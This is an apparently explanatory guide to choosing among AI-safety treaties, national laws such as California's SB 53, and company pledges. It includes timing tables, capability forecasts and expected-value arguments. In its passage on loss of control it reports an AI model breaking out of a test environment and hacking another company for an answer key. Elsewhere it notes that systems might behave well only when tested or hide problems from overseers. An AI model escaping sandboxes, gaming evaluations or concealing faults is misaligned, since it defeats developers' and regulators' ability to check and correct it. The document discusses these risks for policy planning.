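# How to choose between international coordination, national regulation and company commitments in AI safety

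## What is being chosen between

AI governance is the use of laws, institutions, agreements and norms to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. AI safety policy is the part that aims to prevent serious harm from the most capable systems, whether because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Someone working on it can try to bring about an agreement between states, a law within one state, or a commitment by the companies that build the systems. Few people have time to pursue all three fully, so anyone entering the field has to decide how to divide their effort.

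*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, distinguishes levers from pathways. A lever is a tool that a key actor, such as a government or a developer, can use to shape advanced AI, either directly or by changing what other key actors choose. A pathway is a way for people who hold no lever to get those who do to use it. Policy researchers nearly always have to rely on pathways. They cannot sign a treaty, vote on a bill or rewrite a company's policy, but they can brief an official, draft a clause or supply a technical finding at the right moment. A researcher therefore needs to know both how valuable a lever is and how much her own work would change whether, and how well, someone uses it.

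### Few developers, two countries

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators tend to use the amount of computing power used in training instead. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The article also says the threshold is far above any existing model, which is wrong, because Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations. The estimate of the number of companies is more plausible. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, said that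 the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The need for money and chips keeps the number of top developers small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five of them at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI followed in that order, with SpaceXAI at about 615,000. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the order at the top could be different.

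All five are American. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. No third country is close, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea.

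This concentration makes all three approaches easier to use than they would be in an industry of thousands of firms. Commitments from half a dozen companies can cover the American frontier, one state's statute can reach most of the leading companies, and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, if it held, would cover nearly every important developer. The concentration also gives each of those governments something close to a veto. The seven-month gap limits what a purely American measure can achieve. If American developers hold back a dangerous capability they already have, a Chinese developer may reach it within the year unless Beijing adopts some restraint of its own.

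### The levers

An international agreement is made between governments. It may be a treaty, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which legally binds the states that join it, or a political understanding, which depends on leaders keeping their word. The United States and China reached a political understanding when they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Political understandings can be useful without legal force. For example, the governments that met at Bletchley, England, in 2023 commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

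A law here means any rule that a government makes within its own territory, including statutes, executive orders and regulators' rules. SB 53 is a statute, as is the European Union's much broader AI Act. An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the officials under them. Regulators make more detailed rules using powers granted by statute. SB 53, for instance, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that a developer may follow instead of the state's.

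A company commitment is a promise by a developer about its own conduct. A single firm can publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Several firms can also sign a joint pledge, such as the White House accord that six American companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The categories are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so the state can enforce commitments the company drafted itself. A document's content also doesn't reliably show whether it is legally binding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry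 no penalty for a firm that ignores it.

| Lever | Who can adopt it | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by negotiation and then approval at home | The states that join; developers only through those states' own laws | The parties, or an inspectorate that the treaty creates | Sanctions, dispute proceedings, loss of reputation | A state withdraws on the treaty's terms, or the parties replace it |
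| Political understanding | Heads of government or ministers | Nobody in law | Nobody, unless the leaders arrange it | Political cost only | A leader disowns it or lets it lapse |
| Statute (example: SB 53) | A legislature, usually with the signature of a president or governor | Whoever meets its definitions; mostly large frontier developers under SB 53 | The authorities it names; in California the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services | Penalties; up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | Repeal, replacement, a court ruling or an overriding federal law |
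| Executive order | A president or governor | Government agencies; companies only through powers that statutes already give | The executive itself, and courts | Discipline within government | A later order |
| Regulator's rule | An agency to which a statute gives the power | The firms that the statute covers | The agency | The penalties in the statute | The agency revokes it, a court strikes it down, or the legislature removes the power |
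| One company's policy | The company's leadership | The company | The company, or an outside assessor that it admits | Loss of reputation, unless a law attaches a penalty | The company rewrites it |
| Joint pledge (example: the White House accord) | Several companies, sometimes at a government's urging | The signatories, in honour only | The signatories' boards and the auditors they hire | No stated consequence | Signatories leave or stop complying |

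Legally binding rules can be short-lived. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main instrument on AI safety, was issued in 2023 and had been revoked by the end of January 2025. A statute is harder to remove, but Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements." SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. But it has made a company's own policy a little harder to abandon quietly, since a large developer must now publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

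### Reach against speed

International agreements reach more actors than company commitments, because a country that joins one can bind every developer in its territory. But they need the consent of parties whose interests conflict, so they come slowly or not at all. Company commitments need only the consent of the companies that make them, so they come quickly, but they cover only those companies and last only as long as the companies wish. National and state laws fall between the two in reach and speed.

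Three cases suggest how much the options differ in speed. In one case collected in *Advanced AI Governance*, states spent nearly 20 years, from 2004, negotiating a treaty on biodiversity in waters beyond national jurisdiction. A California legislator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and it took effect just under a year later, on 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, about three months after they signed, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These are single cases, measured from different starting points (the date on which talks about the accord began is not public), and the accord's deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for completing an audit. A larger sample would probably show the same ordering, but the size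 of the gaps might differ.

Presidents can reach a political understanding at a single summit, in good part because it can leave out how compliance will be checked. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A treaty with inspections would be much harder to reach. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

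Company commitments are not always narrow either. The companies behind all five developers on Epoch AI's list signed the White House accord, along with Nvidia, so it has wide reach within the United States but none in China. Its weakness is that it states no consequences for a company that does not comply; Trump called it "morally binding", as The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* reports. It is best to assume a trade-off between reach and speed unless the details of a particular proposal show otherwise.

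### What the researcher has to divide

The researcher has time, money, access and credibility. She can put time and money into any approach, but access mostly doesn't transfer, since a good relationship with a company's safety staff is little help in a foreign ministry. Access also expires. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and flipped six governorships, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may now move faster than Congress. Relationships built in 2026 with the outgoing committee chairs are therefore worth less in January 2027. Credibility is the only one of the four resources that careless use can destroy. An expert who publicly vouches for a pledge that the companies then drop will find it harder to persuade the next legislator she approaches.

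It is reasonable to say that a country needs all three levers for AI safety. Prabhakar and colleagues argue that national AI governance is better understood as a portfolio of instruments than as one prominent law. A country has many officials and can staff every part of that portfolio, but one person has to decide how to divide her time. An equal split assumes that the next day of work is worth the same on every lever, and it can leave her with nothing finished. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has 90 working days and that a usable draft of an audit clause takes 60. If she works 30 days on each lever, she produces no clause. She needs to know the marginal value of her effort on each lever, meaning the difference that one more unit of work would make. This may be low for a very important lever on which hundreds of people already work.

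### Four measures and a procedure

Four measures allow a comparison between levers as unlike as a treaty and a company policy. SB 53 illustrates them all.

Time to effect is the time from first proposal until a rule or promise changes what developers do. The date a law comes into force is only a rough proxy, because firms may adjust early or carry on as before. Delay matters because AI develops quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, objected to a federal proposal to block state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

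Coverage is the share of the relevant developers, models and activities that a lever reaches. SB 53's backers raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), a legislative committee's review of the bill. Coverage can also change while the text stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold would cross it in about 17 months.

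Depth is how much a lever requires beyond what developers would do anyway. SB 53's depth is modest because, according to its preamble, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mainly adds a duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protection for employees who raise concerns, and a penalty for breaking their own framework. An earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but the sponsors dropped that requirement in the same round of concessions.

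Implementation means carrying out a rule or promise after its adoption, including staffing, guidance, checking and enforcement. Under California's SB 53, employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for raising concerns. The maximum civil penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so much depends on how that office uses its discretion. Comparisons of national policy can easily miss this. Prabhakar and colleagues, for example, score what a government's instruments provide on paper, and they state that their framework does not estimate success in enforcement.

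The procedure for choosing puts these measures in order. The researcher first decides on the outcome she wants and the horizon, which is the period within which a lever must take effect to be useful. She then estimates each lever's time to effect and sets aside any that would take too long. For the remaining levers, she looks at what companies, legislatures and states have carried out, and at whether progress on one lever helps or blocks another. Next she compares the marginal value of her effort on each lever in numbers, and tests whether the answer holds across the different probabilities that informed people assign. The result is a work plan with signposts, which are observable events named in advance that would lead her to change the plan.

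## Fixing the outcome and the time limit first

A researcher has to specify which harm she wants to prevent before she can say whether a treaty is better than a statute. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate how much risk of each harm would remain under each response. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and they expect superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in everything of strategic importance, to lead to human extinction by default if developers build it soon.

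| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control it worldwide | High | Low | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid |
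| Threat of Sabotage | States hold one another back by threatening to sabotage rival projects | Mid | Low | High |

Someone worried only about misuse would rank Light-Touch last, while someone worried only about war would rank it second, ahead of a national project that does very well against misuse. The ratings are the authors' judgement, and the halt, which they favour, gets the best or joint best score for every harm, so a sceptic may want to discount its scores. The ranking of the other three scenarios still varies with the harm being considered.

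### What it would take to prevent each harm

For each harm, the researcher needs to write down what would have to be true for it not to happen, then use that condition to identify the levers.

The first risk is misuse, in which someone uses AI to help carry out a cyber or biological attack. To prevent it, either attackers must be unable to get a model that gives them real help, or defences against the attack must already be in place. The first condition depends on the few companies at the frontier, which can test models before release, refuse dangerous requests and protect the models from theft. They can commit to these measures within months, and a national law can require them of any firm that won't commit.

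However, because of the seven-month gap with China, American safeguards may only delay an attacker. A delay helps a lot in cybersecurity, because software makers can use it to find and repair flaws. It helps less against biological weapons. In the July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, considers most misuse by weak actors manageable but makes an exception for bioweapons, where attack may be easier than defence. For the same reason, Barnett and Scher doubt that investment in defensive technology would be enough. A researcher who cares about cyberattacks can therefore do much of her work with companies and one national government. If she cares about biological attacks, she also needs either Chinese developers to hold back their most dangerous models or physical defences such as screening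 orders for synthetic DNA.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Preventing it requires every developer to show that a system that could escape control is safe before running it. This includes systems used only inside a company, so a rule that takes effect at public release may come too late. In one case Kokotajlo cites, an OpenAI model under test used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company in search of an answer key.

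Company policies can cover internal use, but competition gives each company a reason to loosen them. National law is the more natural place to start here, because most of the leading developers are in one country. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is wrong, an American slowdown would gain little more time than the length of the American lead, and an international agreement would be needed much sooner.

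A race between states can lead to war and push each side to skip safety work. Preventing such a race requires each government to believe that its rival isn't about to gain a decisive advantage. Domestic law can't provide that assurance by itself, because even if Washington completely restrained its companies, Beijing would still need a way to know. The natural choice is therefore an agreement that both sides can check, although this also depends on domestic law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each state regulate its own developers and that an international agency certify the regulation. States without certified regulation would be unable to import advanced chips.

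### Three broad strategies

Most plans for meeting these conditions are one of three kinds. Under cooperative development, several companies keep building advanced AI under national and international rules that favour careful developers, and society uses the trustworthy systems to strengthen its defences before dangerous ones spread. Under strategic advantage, one country or a group of allies takes charge of its leading AI projects and tries to stay so far ahead that no rival or criminal can threaten it. Under a global moratorium, states agree to stop or sharply slow development beyond a certain level of capability until researchers know how to proceed safely. The main tools are company practice and domestic law for cooperative development, a single government's power for strategic advantage, and an international agreement for a moratorium.

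The choice depends largely on alignment difficulty, which is how hard it is to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. If alignment is easy, a powerful system will do roughly what its builder wants, so it matters a great deal who builds it first. If no known method works, nobody will control the system, so there is no benefit in building it first. Between these cases is a wide range in which techniques that are now experimental would work if developers took enough care. This range is awkward for regulators because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. A company could then pass every evaluation the law requires with an unsafe model.

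The best strategy also depends on how much time is left. With more than 20 years, cooperative development looks best at almost any level of alignment difficulty, because research, regulation and diplomacy all have time to work. With less than five years and fairly easy alignment, the argument for strategic advantage is stronger, because cooperation might come too late and a well-run national project could at least keep others from getting dangerous systems. If alignment is very hard and time is short, only a moratorium addresses the problem. A very short timeline is an argument for a moratorium even when alignment is manageable, since few institutions could cope with the misuse and military instability that might follow within a year or two.

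The strategies also differ in how easily a country can switch to another one later. A government that begins with cooperative development can later tighten its rules or even halt development, but one that begins with a race will find it hard to persuade its rivals that it has stopped. A researcher who is unsure about alignment therefore has a good reason to prefer work that supports cooperative development and leaves a halt possible.

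### Whether a moratorium is attainable

Supporters of a moratorium object to this even-handed treatment. They say that even a modest chance that alignment is hard is enough to justify a moratorium. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher puts that chance at 10%, and counts the delay from a moratorium as 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe as 20. If hard alignment without a moratorium always ends in catastrophe, the expected harm of going ahead is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, compared with 1 unit for a moratorium that works. With these harm values, she should prefer the moratorium whenever the chance of hard alignment is above 5%.

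The usual reply is that she can't choose a moratorium, only try for one. Suppose that the attempt has a 10% chance of success, so its expected benefit is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units. Suppose also that a failed attempt slows only the most careful developers and so raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which does 0.2 units of harm. Failure is 90% likely, so the expected harm is 0.18 units, more than the expected benefit. The objection is right about which outcome would be best if the world could simply decide, but what one person should work on also depends on what happens if she fails.

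As a partial answer, Barnett and Scher want states to start by building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. States could build it before they agree that a halt is necessary, and monitoring AI development would help against terrorism even if states never halted it. This work is less likely to backfire than a campaign for an immediate stop. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy, since researchers might need decades to learn how to resume safely.

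AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes "Plan A", which is less drastic than an indefinite halt. The United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing. Axios' *First look* (2026) presents the plan as a way to prepare for a technology that the world can delay but not avoid. The project estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Neither figure measures how much difference a researcher's own work on the plan would make.

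Some readers of *AI 2040* wanted to go much further. One argued that limits on data centres would fail because researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. He proposed criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. This disagreement affects the choice of lever because governments can count data centres much more easily than they can police ideas. *AI 2040* also described a longer halt, "Plan S", as a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The two camps therefore disagree less about what would be desirable than about what states could achieve and sustain.

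What governments can achieve depends on political will, which may change. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests, with low confidence, that warning signs are growing at roughly the rate needed to frighten governments into an international deal. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If both governments become willing, a verified agreement is worth working on. If only Washington does, the most that law can achieve is domestic pacing. If neither does, the researcher has to rely on companies and on US states such as California.

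### The case for light regulation

Some people think governments should do little for now. Winter and Bullock (2026) make the most useful version of this argument in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They think safety doesn't always slow progress, and they look for policies that reduce risk with little effect on innovation. This approach keeps a government's options open and avoids writing today's guesses about AI into law.

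The US federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI partly because it fears they will discourage development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some supporters of strict AI rules also worry about overregulation. One wrote in a 2023 essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, that the United States generally over-regulates. He still wanted ambitious rules for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of extremely bad outcomes.

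Barnett and Scher call Light-Touch "extremely unsafe" and say they have seen no credible account of how it could last, since governments will want more control as AI gains military and economic importance. In 2025 they described it as close to the existing situation, but that is less true now. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that considers AI too consequential for laissez-faire, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Three states have also passed laws on frontier safety frameworks.

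Waiting is reasonable if clear evidence of danger will come early enough for a government to put a rule into effect before the harm occurs. That may be true for many cyberattacks, because small incidents come before large ones. Waiting is much riskier for loss of control, because a capable system might conceal the problem until it can no longer be corrected. Winter and Bullock emphasize building capacity, which shortens the government's response time, so their proposal is considerably stronger than a plain argument for leaving companies alone.

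### When critical capabilities may arrive

Different harms have different deadlines. AI can already help with serious cyberattacks, so a measure against them is useful only if it works soon. For loss of control, forecasters often look at the automation of AI research, because it could speed up all later AI development. The AI Futures Project tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

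AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, reports that the group's timelines have become slightly shorter and adds a forecast by Brendan Halstead. The website Metaculus pools many people's predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Metaculus figure below is second-hand, from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

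| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2030, previously early 2032 | April 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research and development | Median end of 2028 | July 2026 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
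| Metaculus | AGI | Median February 2033 | September 2026 |

Some developers have predicted earlier dates. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%.

A simple version of the August method shows where the spread comes from. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI would count as an automated coder, and *d* is the time in which uplift minus one doubles, then the automated coder is *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) away. Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*, which give about 21 months, or roughly May 2028.

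The forecast date depends heavily on the first number, which measures how much AI helps programmers now. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With an uplift of 1.2, the date is about May 2029, some 20 months later than with 4.

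The AI Futures Project also extrapolated from company revenue and from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Their forecasts have also changed. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had pushed autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. In the comments on the August update, Lifland agreed that the persistent gap between his dates and Kokotajlo's was somewhat concerning.

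All the August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. This is the right starting point for someone planning a slowdown, because it gives the time available if every attempt at one fails.

### What short and long horizons favour

People who expect to have little time tend to recommend company commitments, which are the quickest option, and also favour powers that governments already have. The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could today require American companies to pace frontier development, with almost no further preparation. People who expect to have more time put more weight on statutes, treaties and new institutions. They can also consider safety mechanisms built into chips, which take years to develop and more years to spread through the world's data centres.

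This advice is sensible but has exceptions. Companies seldom accept costly restraints just because someone asks, and a timely commitment is no help if it changes nothing. A crisis can also make governments act much faster than usual. A short horizon makes a moratorium more valuable but leaves less time to negotiate one.

The bigger mistake is to treat the time limit as a single date. If an agreement has to take effect before the automated coder arrives, Halstead's figures give it a 40% chance of being in time if it takes effect in January 2030 and a 20% chance if it takes effect in January 2035. A researcher who planned around Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 would dismiss both agreements as too late. If she used February 2033 instead, she would treat the first as certain to be in time and the second as certain to be too late.

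With a distribution, she is also less likely to overreact to news. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% because the forecast seemed too certain. That change raises the chance that a 2030 agreement is in time from 30% to 40%, which might shift some of her effort but would rarely justify dropping a project. Asking which work would have helped if the capability arrived in 2028, in 2031 or in 2036 is more useful than arguing about which year is right.

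### A problem statement

Before she compares any levers, the researcher should be able to put all of this into one paragraph. It should include the harm, the condition that would prevent it, the horizon as a set of probabilities, and the assumptions that would change the plan if false. In the following example, the 25% is invented, the later probabilities are Halstead's for the automated coder, and the rest is one possible set of judgements.

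The plan aims to stop an American developer from losing control of an unreleased AI system that it uses for its own AI research. The five largest American developers must let an outside assessor test such systems before they use them widely, and must stop if the safeguards fail. Chinese developers are about seven months behind, so American action alone may gain only months, which a later agreement with Beijing would have to extend. If no government slows development, the dangerous capability has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A measure that takes effect at the end of 2027 has a 75% chance of being in time, and one that takes effect in January 2030 has a 40% chance. The plan assumes that alignment is moderately hard, so that careful testing can catch most failures. If strong evidence showed that no known method works, the aim would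 become a halt in both countries. If Chinese developers caught up, an agreement with Beijing would have to come first.

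## Estimating how long each lever takes to have effect

A measure that binds developers by the end of 2027 is far more likely to be in time than one that binds them in 2030, so the researcher needs to estimate when each lever would take effect. News reports usually give the date of adoption, when a governor signs a bill or ministers sign a treaty, but developers may not have to change anything for years afterwards. She will get a better estimate if she divides the delay into stages and looks at how long each stage took in comparable cases.

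### Five stages

The timeline starts at proposal, when someone puts forward a text or governments open formal talks. Adoption is when those with the power to approve the text do so. A rule enters into force when it begins to exist in law, and it applies when its duties start to bind developers. Enforcement begins when an authority can check compliance and act on what it finds.

The last two stages, entry into force and enforcement, can be far apart. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Company pledges are quick largely because they have neither stage.

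In the table, the last column runs from the first proposal to the first duties, except where it gives another starting point.

| Case | First proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | First duties apply | First power to check or enforce | Time to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958, Irish proposal at the UN | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 5 March 1970 | February 1972, first full safeguards agreement (Finland) | 11 years |
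| Montreal Protocol | December 1986, protocol talks open | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 1 July 1989, freeze on CFCs | June 1990, interim procedure for non-compliance | 2 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980, working group | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 29 April 1997 | June 1997, first inspections | 17 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 4 years 3 months |
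| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2027 | Same date | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2028 | Same date | 7 years 3 months |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Governor's veto, 29 September 2024 | Never | Never | Never | Failed |
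| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| FRONTIER Act | 4 June 2026, discussion draft | Pending | Pending | Pending | Pending | More than 6 months |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 4 May 2023, meeting with company heads | 21 July 2023 | None | At once | None | 11 weeks |
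| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not public | 21 May 2024 | None | February 2025, deadline for publishing frameworks | None | 9 months from signing |
| White House accord, 2026 | Not public | 29 September 2026 | None | 31 December 2026, deadline for hiring an auditor | None | 3 months from signing |

As expected, pledges are fastest and treaties slowest, but the Montreal Protocol was faster than the EU's AI Act. These times depend heavily on the starting point. States negotiated the protocol in only nine months, but they had been formally discussing the ozone layer since January 1982 and had signed a framework convention in 1985. The first duties took effect seven and a half years after those discussions began. SB 53 took a year, or almost two counting from SB 1047, the more demanding bill that the same senator had sponsored the year before. The longer figure is more useful for someone starting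 a campaign from nothing, and the shorter one for someone joining an effort that is already well advanced.

A clause added to a bill already in progress can also take less time from proposal to effect than the bill as a whole. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for them in its negotiating position in June 2023, and they applied about 26 months later. For a researcher who needs a law to take effect soon, amending a bill already in progress may be the only option.

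### A bill in progress

The FRONTIER Act shows how to treat an unfinished effort. It began as part of a 269-page draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a text released for comment before formal introduction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split up the draft because, as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the bill was referred to committee that day. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

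By late November, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, had outlined a revision but not released the text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress convenes, which happens on 3 January 2027. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, will probably then chair the committee that holds the bill, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). The bill's sponsors can reuse the draft, but the formal steps will start again. In a set of past cases, this bill's delay is best recorded as "more than six months". Leaving the bill out, or treating six months as its final delay, would make federal legislation look faster than it is.

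### The European postponement

A law may take effect later than its published date of application. Until July 2026, the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers and schools use to assess people, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027. Systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, got an extra year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* had earlier listed a full roll-out by 2 August 2027, and the Commission now gives 2 August 2028.

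The amendment itself took effect only six days before the old duties would have applied. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026*. Talks between Parliament and member states failed in late April 2026, but they reached a deal on 7 May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council adopted the text on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 24 July as the publication date, and the law firm Cooley gives 27 July as the date of entry into force. Until then, companies had to prepare for the old deadline even though they expected it to be dropped.

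For stand-alone systems, the time between entry into force and application grew from 24 months to 40, an increase of two-thirds. The total time from the 2021 proposal to application grew by only a quarter. Estimates should therefore allow for slippage mainly in the stages after adoption, although one case isn't enough to determine how much.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, and that the high-risk duties were postponed. Preparation probably explains some of the difference. A code of practice for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025, while the technical standards that companies needed for high-risk systems were late. A law is likely to be late if its supporting documents are behind schedule, so researchers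 can check these documents when estimating how long other laws will take.

Some laws never take effect. Colorado postponed the duties in its 2024 AI Act from February to June 2026, then replaced the act before they applied.

### What made the fast cases fast

The quickest treaty on nuclear safety followed the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986. States opened a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents for signature five months later, and it entered into force on 27 October. The accident gave states a motive, but negotiators could also start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued in 1985. The convention also required little of its members beyond a prompt warning.

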